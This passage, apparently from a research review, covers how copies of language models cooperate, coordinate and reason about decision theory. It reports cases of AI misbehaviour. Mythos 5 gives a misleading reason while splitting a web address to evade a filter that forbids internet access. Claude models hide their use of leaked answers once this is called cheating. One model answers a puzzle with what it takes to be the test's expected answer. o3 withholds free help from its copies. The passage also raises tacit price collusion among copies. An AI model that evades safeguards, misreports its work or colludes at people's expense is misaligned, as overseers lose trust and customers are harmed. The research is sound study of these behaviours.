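These results favour the evidential account over loyalty to one's own model. In Za and colleagues' comparison, cooperation follows the expected connection between choices, and in Kundu and colleagues' experiments, it changes with the payoffs roughly as the evidential formula requires. But models evidently differ in how they treat similar agents. Gemini with high reasoning effort fits the formula nearly exactly, while GPT-5.4 mini doesn't fit it at all, and causal reasoning better describes its play in the dilemma.

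Team reasoning hasn't had a comparable test. Kundu and colleagues told every model that both agents were trying to earn points for themselves, so that models wouldn't mistake the score for an instruction to coordinate. This was a sensible precaution, but as noted earlier, it also discourages team reasoning. The absence of team reasoning in their study is therefore what we would expect from models that followed the instruction.

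The result that looks most like team reasoning comes from Long and Teplica's third study, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 gave more to named copies when all the players had the collective instruction. A shared aim and a shared name could have strengthened identification with the group. But the named prompt in this study may have used friendlier words, and the 20 rounds allow reciprocity. A single-round version with the harsher matrix, a common goal and identical wording would test whether the effect is real.

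Sample size matters less than wording here, but it still matters. With ten answers per condition, a cooperation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. Even ten cooperative answers out of ten are weaker evidence than they appear, since a model that cooperates 75% of the time would produce them in about 6% of experiments. Ten answers per condition are enough to make the broad rise from 0% to 100% cooperation convincing, but not to pin down the exact score at which a given model switches.

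Kundu and colleagues also chose comparatively cheap models to limit their costs, so stronger ones may behave differently. Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which they cite. It found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If these attitudes carry over into how models play, stronger models should cooperate more reliably with agents they take to be similar, as Gemini did when it reasoned for longer. They would not necessarily become more generous to players they know nothing about.

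## How language models match and avoid each other's choices

In the dilemma experiments, the instruction to earn points for oneself discouraged team reasoning. Coordination games avoid this problem because both players benefit from the same outcomes. Team reasoning also best explains people's choices in these games, so they are a natural place to look for it in copies of a model.

### One question with three kinds of reward

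In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things from 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Players could give any valid answer. In the unrewarded version, they only had to name something. In the matching version, they earned a reward if their answer was the same as another player's, and in the differing version, they earned it if their answers differed. People played only with people, and models only with models.

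Each model answered every question 50 times per version, in separate runs, and the researchers calculated how often two answers agreed.

| Players | Unrewarded | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The unrewarded column gives the *baseline agreement*, which is how often two players give the same answer when nothing rewards matching. Most of the copies' 72% agreement in the rewarded version is baseline agreement. Copies already agree 58% of the time without a reward, so the reward adds only 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. Copies match more often than people by 41 points with the reward, but they were already 44 points ahead without it.

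This comparison slightly understates the effect of the reward, because only the matching prompt told the models to "think thoroughly". When those words were added to the unrewarded prompt for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Copies of the same 14 models agree about 73% of the time when matching is rewarded, so the reward adds about 28 percentage points. Copies do adjust to the reward, but more than half of their agreement occurs without it.

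Individual models responded very differently:

| Model | Unrewarded | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Gemma had the highest matching score of the 16 models, but it agreed with itself just as often when agreeing meant losing the reward, so we can't tell from its score whether it considers the other player. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less often when matching was rewarded than when nothing was. This may be due to the instruction to think, since Claude wrote no reasoning in the unrewarded version, and random sampling is more likely to make two runs diverge when the text is longer.

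### How the same habit helps and hurts

A simple example shows why copies are good at matching and bad at differing. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and a model picks A with probability q. Two copies that draw independently both pick A with probability q² and both pick B with probability (1 − q)². They therefore agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and differ with probability 2q(1 − q).

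| Chance of picking A | Copies agree | Copies differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A stronger habit makes the copies better at matching and worse at differing, even if neither reasons about the other. When the goal is to differ and there are two possible answers, they can do no better than each tossing a fair coin, which succeeds half the time. With n possible answers, choosing uniformly at random makes them differ with probability (n − 1)/n, or about 92% for the twelve months. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who chooses this way gets this success rate whatever the other player does.

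Players with different habits can do better than that. If one model picks A 90% of the time and another picks A 10% of the time, they agree in only 18% of games. This is probably why different models agreed much less often than copies when the game rewarded different choices.

Trying to be unpredictable doesn't help if a copy tries in the same way. When the models were rewarded for differing, 30% of their answers to the month question were September, which wasn't among their five most common answers in the version without a reward. Many runs seem to have avoided the obvious months and settled on the same less obvious one. Two of these answers would both be September 9% of the time, whereas two months picked evenly at random would match 8.3% of the time.

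### Making the answers more random

Ballestero and colleagues ran ten of the models at their highest and lowest temperature settings. As expected, the highest temperature reduced agreement in all three versions, and the lowest increased it. An operator who raises the temperature to help copies differ therefore also makes it harder for them to match. Even at these extremes, people were still better than models at differing, and models were still better at matching.

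The researchers also tried to make the runs less alike by giving each one the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of a human participant. These personas moved the models' results closer to people's, but people were still much better at differing. Between different models, personas made matching worse and did not improve differing.

The researchers got better results with a more direct method. They asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers (or all of them, if there were fewer) and then choose one at random. Two copies using this method agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the differing version. So the models knew plenty of answers and could have used a better method than the one they chose. They still didn't draw evenly, since even draws would have produced agreement about 2% of the time. When one copy drew from a list and the other played the ordinary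 differing version, they agreed only 4% of the time, because they were no longer choosing in the same way.

### Telling a model that it faces a copy

The main experiment described the other player only as "another LLM". In a further test, the prompt described "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". Agreement rose by 1.7 points when the models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2 points when they were rewarded for differing. Their written reasoning changed much more. When the models had to match, it included more discussion of answers that stand out as unique, and when they had to differ, it included more discussion of choosing at random.

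The small effect on matching may look like evidence against evidential reasoning, but it isn't. Suppose the copy goes along with an instance's answer with probability b, and otherwise gives answer x with probability r(x). An instance that answers x then matches with probability

b + (1 − b) · r(x)

A higher b makes every answer more likely to match, but the best answer remains the one with the highest r(x). An instance could therefore fully account for its similarity to the copy and still have no reason to change its answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, b determines which action is better.

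When instances are rewarded for choosing differently, learning that the other player is a copy should matter more. If an instance tries to outguess its copy, they will probably both make the same guess about each other, so it has a good reason to choose at random instead. The models' reasoning shifted toward random choice but their results barely did, perhaps because they are poor at choosing each option with equal probability.

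### What models find obvious

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for an option that stands out to people trying to coordinate. Models evidently favor such options when rewarded for matching. Without the reward, 37% of the numbers they chose were 7, 33% were 42, and only 6% were 1. With it, 79% were 1. The share of E among their letter choices likewise rose from 8% to 50%. People in earlier experiments also switched to 1 when they needed to match.

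This change seems to come from the models choosing a number that would suit a player who is trying to match. Habit alone can't explain it, because the models usually answer 7. Nor can the simplest kind of guesswork, since a player who expects the other to give its usual answer should also answer 7.

Language models may have learned to match each other's choices from texts about coordination games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes an example of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning about a choice between two options, Alpha and Beta, where matching on either is equally good. The model identifies the problem as a coordination game, mentions Schelling points and picks Alpha, partly because it comes first in the alphabet. Most models in that benchmark coordinated in a similar way.

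Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the word questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The table compares two of their tasks, choosing freely and trying to match. Each score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. The Llama and Qwen rows each combine several large models from one family.

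| Players | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, matching | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People agree at close to chance levels when choosing freely, and much more when they try to match. The models already agree much more than people when choosing freely, and improve only a little when they try to match. In one Nottingham question, about which prize to win, models from different families agreed slightly more when choosing freely (2.80) than when trying to match (2.71), while people improved from 1.46 to 4.33 by converging on money.

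Models also differed from people in which options they treated as the obvious choice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess a partner's choice favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while models usually chose whichever option was listed first.

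A model can score high by always taking the first option, without reasoning about the other player. Aharon and colleagues showed each list in three different orders. If each order began with a different option, such a model would still score about 1.6 on a five-option question, because each run would share its order with about a third of the others. If every copy read the same prompt, their choices would always match. More reasoning didn't remove the habit, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments before taking the first option.

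### When copies know different things

Copies at work will often have different instructions, so they need to choose based on what they both know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models. They told one instance of a model that it was a tailor and another that it was a surgeon. The two had to choose the same word from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle" without communicating. The researchers varied what the players knew about each other's jobs, and told both players who knew what.

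| What the players know | Best word | How most models did |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches, which fits both jobs | Both chose it in fewer than half of games |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel, since both know about the surgeon | Both chose it in about 20% to 30% of games |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle, which fits neither job | Almost always failed, unless told to think about the other's knowledge |

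Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Even this model struggled when neither player knew the other's job, unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most other models still succeeded in only 10% to 30% of these games.

Team reasoning predicts the best word in all three cases, because a team can base its plan only on what both members know. Simply guessing the other player's word fails when each knows the other's job, because the tailor will say "scalpel" to match the surgeon, who will say "fabric" to match the tailor. But a model could choose "stitches" just by noticing that the word relates to both jobs, so success in this case is weak evidence of team reasoning.

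The case where neither knows the other's job is a better test. Models usually failed it by choosing the word for their own job, which the other player couldn't know. Lahno and Lahno's participants made a similar mistake, so it isn't unique to models. Each model played only ten games per combination of knowledge and prompt, so small differences between models mean little.

### Giving each copy a different role

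Copies can do better than random drawing if something distinguishes them. A random number helps only if each copy gets its own, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes one solution, in which each agent generates a random string and sends it to the others. If the strings are all different, the agents can sort them and take roles by position. Without either randomness or some difference between them, identical agents can't divide the work.

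Sinishaw and colleagues' benchmark included games that reward two copies of a model for choosing different actions. On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium prediction and −1 is the worst possible outcome, several small open models scored below −0.5 in these games but above 0 in games that reward matching. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game.

Two copies with identical information couldn't score that high when the game rewards different choices. If each picks between two options with equal probability, they score about 0, and no other shared habit does better. GPT-5.6 Luna must therefore have used some difference between the two instances, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. A team reasoner would use these labels to take its part in the best joint plan, but a model could do equally well by following a shared rule out of habit, such as "Player 1 takes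 the first option".

Players can also take their roles from positions on a board. Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players each decide, for every disc on a board, which of them should get it. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A natural solution is to give each disc to the nearer player. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with recorded human choices, the pair together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. The result shows that a language model can divide things well when the situation suggests how, although the model wasn't playing a copy of itself.

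*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap", in which identical agents fail both to split up and to converge when they should. Random sampling doesn't vary their choices enough to divide the work, and asking them to predict each other makes their choices diverge when they need to match. Agents did better in all three test environments when they reasoned from their shared situation. Thom and colleagues suspected that trying to predict each other also held back the friends in their study. Reasoning from the shared situation is closer to team reasoning than predicting each other is, although an agent could do it without thinking of the group as "us".

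### Do these results show team reasoning?

A high rate of matching is poor evidence of team reasoning, because shared habits produce most of it. The switch from 7 to 1 is better evidence, since it shows models choosing an answer that works for both players. But a model could also switch because it predicts that the other player will use focal points, which is ordinary individual reasoning.

The version in which players try to give different answers separates the accounts more clearly. When nothing tells the players apart, a team reasoner should draw at random, because that is the best joint plan. Cognitive hierarchy theory instead predicts that a player will expect the other to give an obvious answer and so pick an obscure one. Ballestero and colleagues found that the models' reasoning in this version was mostly about obscure answers. Their choices also clustered on a few answers, as we would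 expect if both copies tried to outguess each other. This counts against team reasoning in these models, most of which date from 2024 and 2025. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might work out that it should draw at random and then do it badly.

People's habits vary so much that they agreed only 14% of the time when nothing was at stake. They had much less agreement to avoid, so their success at differing isn't evidence of team reasoning either.

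No published study seems to have given language models a Hi-Lo test in which team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory predict different choices. Affonso used six coordination games, including two stag hunts and a focal-point game, but none was Hi-Lo. Sinishaw and colleagues chose payoffs that avoid ties, so some of their matching games were probably close to Hi-Lo, but both theories predict the best match in such games. Aharon and colleagues took their questions from experiments that tested the two theories against each other, but they measured how well models coordinate and did not compare the theories.

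The game with four options worth 10 and one worth 9 would be a good place to start, with the options shuffled separately for each copy. The experimenter should first check that copies choosing among the 10s pick the same one about a quarter of the time. If a shared habit leads them to the same 10 more than 90% of the time, choosing a 10 earns them more than 9 on average, and even a team reasoner would have no reason to pick the 9.

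## What models say about why they cooperate

Language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *trace*, could help us tell the accounts apart when choices alone can't. But a trace may misdescribe what produced the choice, so we need to check it against other evidence.

### Seventeen kinds of justification

Kundu and colleagues gave the traces from their similarity experiments to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which marked the kinds of justification in each one. They had defined 17 kinds in advance. These five matter most here:

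| Justification | What the judge model looked for | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Individual utility | Seeking the highest payoff for oneself | Any selfish reasoner |
| Superrationality | The players are alike, so they will probably decide alike, and each takes this into account | Evidential reasoning |
| Independent decisions | One's own choice has no impact on the other's | Causal reasoning |
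| Social welfare | Seeking the highest combined payoff, even at a cost to oneself | Altruism or team reasoning |
| Trust | Whether the other player can be relied on to cooperate | Reciprocity, or Sugden's assurance |

Every model treated individual utility as an important consideration in every scenario. Superrational arguments became steadily more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces. Appeals to social welfare remained rare. The models described the other player as independent at low similarity, then as statistically correlated and finally as predictable as similarity rose.

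The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so any model that followed it would write about its own payoff and leave out the group's. This could explain why the models appear to use "I" reasoning and hardly any "we" reasoning. The rise in superrational arguments is more informative, because the instruction stayed the same while the similarity changed.

None of the 17 categories describes team reasoning. "Social welfare" describes what a player wants, not how the player reasons from that goal to an action. If a model wrote, "Our best plan is for both of us to cooperate, so I'll do my part," the judge might have filed this under superrationality, since it treats the players alike, or under "Others". The lack of appeals to social welfare is therefore better evidence against altruism than against team reasoning.

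### Two answers to the same prompt

Kundu and colleagues also read some traces themselves. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, and they print an example of each.

In the cooperative trace, the model treats 80% as the chance that the other player reaches the same conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. In the other trace, the model notes that both players are rational, face the same payoffs and have the same dominant action. It writes, "We should both reach the same conclusion", and defects.

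The trace that uses "we" is the one that ends in defection, so counting pronouns won't reveal team reasoning. Looking at which outcomes a model compares is more useful. In the first trace, Haiku let the other player's action vary with its own, as an evidential reasoner would. A team reasoner would compare all the combinations of the two players' actions and ask which is best for the pair.

GPT-5.4 mini's trace at 100% similarity contains the same argument as Haiku's second trace, which shows that a model can fully accept the correlation and still reason causally.

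The closest thing to "we" reasoning in the published examples comes from Kimi K2.6 at 50% similarity, where both actions have the same evidential expected value. Kimi calculates that each action is worth 1 + p, which is correct if p is the chance that the other player cooperates when it isn't following Kimi's choice. Kimi then chooses to maximize p and cooperates. A player can't choose the other player's probability, so this step makes sense only if Kimi is choosing one policy for both players. It could equally be an algebra mistake. In another run at the same similarity, Kimi broke the tie by defecting, because that has the higher minimum payoff.

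Haiku cooperates 70% of the time, so two instances choosing independently would make the same choice in only 58% of games. An instance that assumes an 80% chance of matching therefore overestimates how often its copy agrees with it.

### How models write about matching

The models had less reason to write selfishly in the coordination experiments, since both players wanted the same outcome. Ballestero and colleagues looked for two kinds of thought in those traces. With *secondary salience*, a player asks what the other player will probably find obvious. With *Schelling salience*, a player looks for an answer that stands out as unique, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris, without necessarily guessing at the other's habits.

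Secondary salience is individual reasoning, because the player starts by predicting what the other will choose. Schelling salience is closer to team reasoning, because the player looks for a rule that would work if both followed it. Models wrote about both when the game rewarded matching. Ballestero and colleagues point out that earlier researchers could not tell the two apart in people, because choices alone don't reveal the reasoning behind them.

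The models' written reasoning was often inconsistent with their results. In the version that rewarded different answers, they often explained the strategic logic correctly but still gave the same answer too often. Telling them that they faced a copy also changed their reasoning far more than their results.

### Asking models about decision theory

Researchers can also ask models directly how an agent should treat its copies. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of questions for this, now called DTBench. The set contains 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

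Of these, 407 test *capability*, such as whether the model can work out what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case. These have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 test *attitude*, such as whether the model would itself recommend taking one box. These have no agreed answers, so researchers record how often a model's answers match evidential decision theory. Scoring the two separately is useful because a model might take one box only through misunderstanding the problem, and a low capability score would be a sign of that.

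Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported that more capable models leaned further towards the evidential answers. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduced the finding and added that both capability and agreement with evidential theory rose when a model spent more effort on reasoning. Gemini's play in the similarity experiments changed in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists no decision-theory evaluation in its contents.

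The June card also mentions an argument that training should push models the other way. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. Suppose a developer trains a model on the standard matrix against its own copies and rewards each answer with the points it earns. A defecting answer earns 1 point more on average than a cooperative one, whatever share of the copies cooperate. Training would therefore favour defection, even though all the copies score lower as defection spreads. The trend towards evidential answers suggests that either current models have had little training of this kind or something else outweighs it.

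### Evidential or functional?

Critics objected that the questions can't show which theory the models are moving towards. Functional decision theory, which selects the best output for a shared procedure, gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on almost all the questions. One of the question set's creators agreed that the trend fits both theories about equally well. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the April card, reports that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses evidential decision theory.

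The theories disagree in a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal is about to cost the agent $150 million, or the agent will pay if it gets the letter. An agent that gets the letter and pays can therefore be sure there is no scandal. Under evidential theory, the agent should pay, because losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million.

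Functional theory compares the two rules instead. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a scandal. An agent whose rule is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $105 million on average (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150). An agent whose rule is to refuse loses $15 million on average (0.1 × 150).

Anthropic examined 102 traces in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it followed functional theory 10 times. This suggests that the model tends to follow functional theory when the two conflict, but the evidence is only 12 traces and depends on the model's own view of what each theory recommends.

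A breakdown of Opus 4.7's answers supports the critics less. Emery Cooper, who worked on the question set, examined 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, functional theory gives the evidential answer too, so a preference for functional theory can't explain the disagreement. Cooper left out another 16 questions that measure attitudes poorly. In one, an assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as causal theory prescribes, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no every time. The scoring counts "no" as the causal answer, but a model could give it for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

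Another suggested check is whether a model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem also smokes in the example described earlier, a combination that would fit functional theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, reports this combination. But evidential theorists who accept the tickle defence also make both choices, so the combination doesn't distinguish the theories.

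Functional and evidential reasoners would both cooperate with an exact copy that chooses at the same time, so the basic experiment can't distinguish them. If an instance has already seen its copy cooperate, a functional reasoner may still cooperate, while one using the ordinary evidential formula would defect. Showing models a copy's move before they choose would therefore reveal more about which reasoning they use than another survey of their attitudes.

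### How far to trust a trace

A model answering questions about decision theory may be trying to give the expected answer. In one trace on XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 identifies the puzzle, recalls the paper it comes from and notes which answer the paper defends. It then writes, "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledges that the choice may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

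Traces can also misdescribe a model's reasons in ordinary work. In one of Anthropic's tests, the rules forbade direct internet access. Mythos 5 wrote that it was only checking whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments to get it past a filter. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, into short descriptions. These described the fragments as a deliberate trick to evade the filter. Anthropic warns that such descriptions can contain fabrications, but splitting the address also contradicts the model's stated reason.

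The label a prompt gives an action can affect whether a model admits to it. In another test, Claude models solved problems on a system where the answers could leak. When the prompt called it "cheating" to use leaked information, all the models became less likely to mention in their final explanations that they had done so. A model that has learned that cooperation sounds good, or that defection sounds rational, might likewise give reasons that suit the reader.

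Training can make this worse if it rewards what a model writes in its reasoning. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that an error exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to this kind of training in 7.8% of episodes. Nobody has shown that this affected their traces about copies, but it is a reason not to treat those traces as a neutral record.

In one condition, Kundu and colleagues asked Gemini only for a decision, with no written reasoning. Its cooperation still rose with similarity in much the same way, so the written calculation isn't necessary for the general pattern. Gemini may do a similar calculation without writing it down, or it may have learned that high similarity goes with cooperation, with the arithmetic added as a justification.

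The payoff experiments make a bare association less likely, because several models began cooperating at lower similarity when the other player stood to gain more, as the calculation predicts. However, the models wrote out their reasoning in those experiments. Repeating the experiments without written reasoning would show whether the similarity threshold still moves. An experimenter could also change a number in a half-finished trace, such as replacing the 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.2. If the model still cooperated, its choice probably didn't depend on the calculation.

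### A cooperative tendency inside open models

Researchers can look for the cause of a choice inside models whose weights are public. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) does this for the prisoner's dilemma with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model played 50 rounds against itself. When asked to give only an action, with no reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected.

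A model processes text through a series of layers, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated which action the model favoured after each one. Llama-3-8B favoured defecting through the first 24 of its 32 layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% at the final layer. The larger Llama-3-70B showed the same late rise, but its probability fell only to 82% at the final layer. A model can therefore defect even when its estimated probability of cooperating was high shortly before the final layer.

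They also found a pattern of activity in Llama-3-8B that controls the choice. Setting its strength at a single layer could move the model from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. This is stronger evidence than a trace, because they changed the suspected cause directly and saw the choice change.

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" trigger the tendency to cooperate. It survived when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when they gave the actions neutral labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the larger models defect much more often. So the models seem to cooperate in response to the wording rather than because of any view about the other player or the pair.

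This tendency can't easily explain the similarity experiments, since Kundu and colleagues labelled the actions A0 and A1. It matters more for studies that use the word "cooperate" in the prompt and ask for an immediate answer. The four models are also fairly old, and the prompts used to study their internals left out the usual chat formatting, so newer models may work differently.

The same method could test evidential reasoning. A researcher would look for internal activity that tracks the similarity stated in the prompt, then raise or lower that activity without changing the prompt. If the model switched to cooperating near the calculated threshold, and still did so when new payoffs moved that threshold, its internal estimate of similarity would be causing the choice, whatever reasons it wrote down.

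## What follows for many instances deployed at once

Suppose thousands of instances of one model book medical appointments for different users through the same website. An instance can improve its own user's chances by checking for free slots every second instead of every minute. If they all do this, the website slows down and everyone waits longer. This is a public goods game with many more players than in the experiments described so far. The three accounts differ on what would make the instances check less often.

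An evidential reasoner holds back if it thinks enough of the others will hold back when it does. Anything that makes their decisions less alike weakens this reason to hold back. For example, one user may have told their instance to get a slot no matter what, another may have given theirs a tool that checks automatically, and others may use a different company's model.

A team reasoner's choice depends on who it counts as "us". An instance that counts everyone who uses the website checks once a minute, while one that counts only itself and its user checks every second and treats the other instances as competitors. Users' instructions favour the smaller team, because each user asks for their own appointment. The website could encourage the larger one by explaining the shared problem to every instance that connects.

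Reciprocity requires memory and identifiable partners. A new instance doesn't remember yesterday's bookings, and if requests are anonymous, the website can't treat a greedy instance differently next time. The website could judge instances by their model instead, but then the model's reputation becomes a public good too. An instance that behaves badly gets the whole benefit for its user, while thousands of others share the damage to the model's reputation. Lasting accounts for each user would solve this. But records alone may not be enough, since Tewolde reports that agents with access to reputations expressed far more uncertainty about other players' intentions than agents using other mechanisms.

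### How similarity scales

If each of the other n − 1 agents independently makes the same change as a given agent with probability b, the chance that they all do is bⁿ⁻¹. At b = 0.95, that chance is 95% for two agents, 63% for ten, 8% for fifty and 0.6% for a hundred.

This matters most when a group succeeds only if every agent takes part. Suppose n agents could switch to a better file format, but the switch works only if they all make it. Each agent loses 1 point by switching and gets 2 points if everyone switches. If nobody has switched yet, an evidential reasoner gains by switching only if 2bⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 1.

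In a public goods game, each contribution pays out separately, so an agent's expected payoff depends on how many others join on average. The next table shows the similarity above which an evidential reasoner takes part in three kinds of task. In the middle column, contributions grow by half and the agents split the total, as before. In the last column, each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor and gives half a point to every agent, however many there are. Useful information can work like this, because giving it to one agent leaves no less for the others.

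| Agents | Everyone must take part | Agents split a pot that grows by half | Each contribution benefits every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 93% | 63% | 11% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 66% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 67% | 0.1% |

The high thresholds in the first column apply only to starting the switch. Once everyone has switched, an agent that switches back loses a point overall, so even a causal reasoner stays with the new format. A deployer may therefore do better by making the new format the default than by trying to make the agents more alike.

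Team reasoning has the same difficulty with large groups. If each agent independently sees the switch as a problem for "us" with probability w, then under Bacharach's formula the plan to switch is worth an average of 2wⁿ − w points. This is positive only if wⁿ⁻¹ is above one half, the same threshold as for similarity.

Similarity can also vary within a group. Kundu and colleagues' formula depends on the sum of an agent's similarities to the others. In a group of ten whose pot grows by half, that sum must reach about 5.67 for contributing to be worthwhile. An agent that is 95% similar to six of the others and unrelated to the remaining three has a total of 5.7, which is just enough. In the file format example, starting would be pointless if three unrelated agents hadn't switched. Real groups may do worse than these calculations suggest, since several models mostly stopped contributing when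 a third player joined.

Copies may not join independently, because a model update or a phrase in a shared prompt can change them all at once. If a single shared cause determined whether the others joined, the chance that they all did would stay at 95% for any number of agents. The formula assumes independence, so it can greatly underestimate how often copies act together, including when they all make the same mistake.

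### When copies agree too much

Ballestero and colleagues use a simple model of hiring to illustrate the harm of too much agreement. Half of the job seekers are highly productive. Two firms can each hire a quarter of the job seekers, and each uses an AI agent to screen applications. Each agent can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative but misleading about different people. If both agents read the same kind of document, 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads letters.

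When both agents read CVs, the firms want the same people, and together they must hire everyone in the top half of the CV ranking. When the agents read different documents, the firms want partly different people, so each can set a higher standard and still fill its posts. An applicant whose CV undersells them gets a second chance only if the other firm reads the letters.

Two copies with nothing to tell them apart could each choose a document at random, which would give an average of 71%. If they shared a habit of choosing CVs 90% of the time, the average would be just under 70%. The average can reach 73% only if something gives the copies different roles or the firms use agents with different habits.

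The same problem limits the value of asking many copies for their opinion. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. If N agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 forecasters, and increasing the number from five to forty made almost no difference.

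Across four model families, the correlation was 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between different models. Giving copies roles such as sceptic or domain expert also reduced it. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made shared errors unusually frequent, so these figures may not hold for other tasks.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Even copies with the same stated goal may fail to help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten instances of one model. Each instance always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. For 20 rounds, the instances could request pieces from each other and send them for free while keeping their own copies. The prompt told them all to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

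All three accounts give an instance a reason to share. A team reasoner would share because sharing helps the group. An evidential reasoner that knew the others were copies would expect them to share if it shared. A reciprocator would have 20 rounds to benefit from being helpful.

A simple program that always requested, sent and submitted whatever it could completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50%, and o3 only 17%, even though o3 is more capable than o3-mini.

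To test whether instances couldn't do the tasks or were withholding help, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's output, so it could request information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. When senders received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3's output nearly tripled.

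This is good evidence that o3 withheld information, but the evidence for o3-mini is weaker. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. Its output *fell* from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, which is hard to explain by unwillingness alone. It may have struggled with the number of requests.

o3 seems to have applied a habit of reciprocity where it wasn't needed, by holding out for trades when everyone would have done better by giving information freely. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that giving copies a common goal doesn't guarantee that they will reason as a team. Telling them exactly what to do helped too. An instruction to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's output.

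### When other people pay for the cooperation

If copies set prices for competing shops, cooperating with each other means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. They can do this without exchanging messages, a practice economists call tacit collusion.

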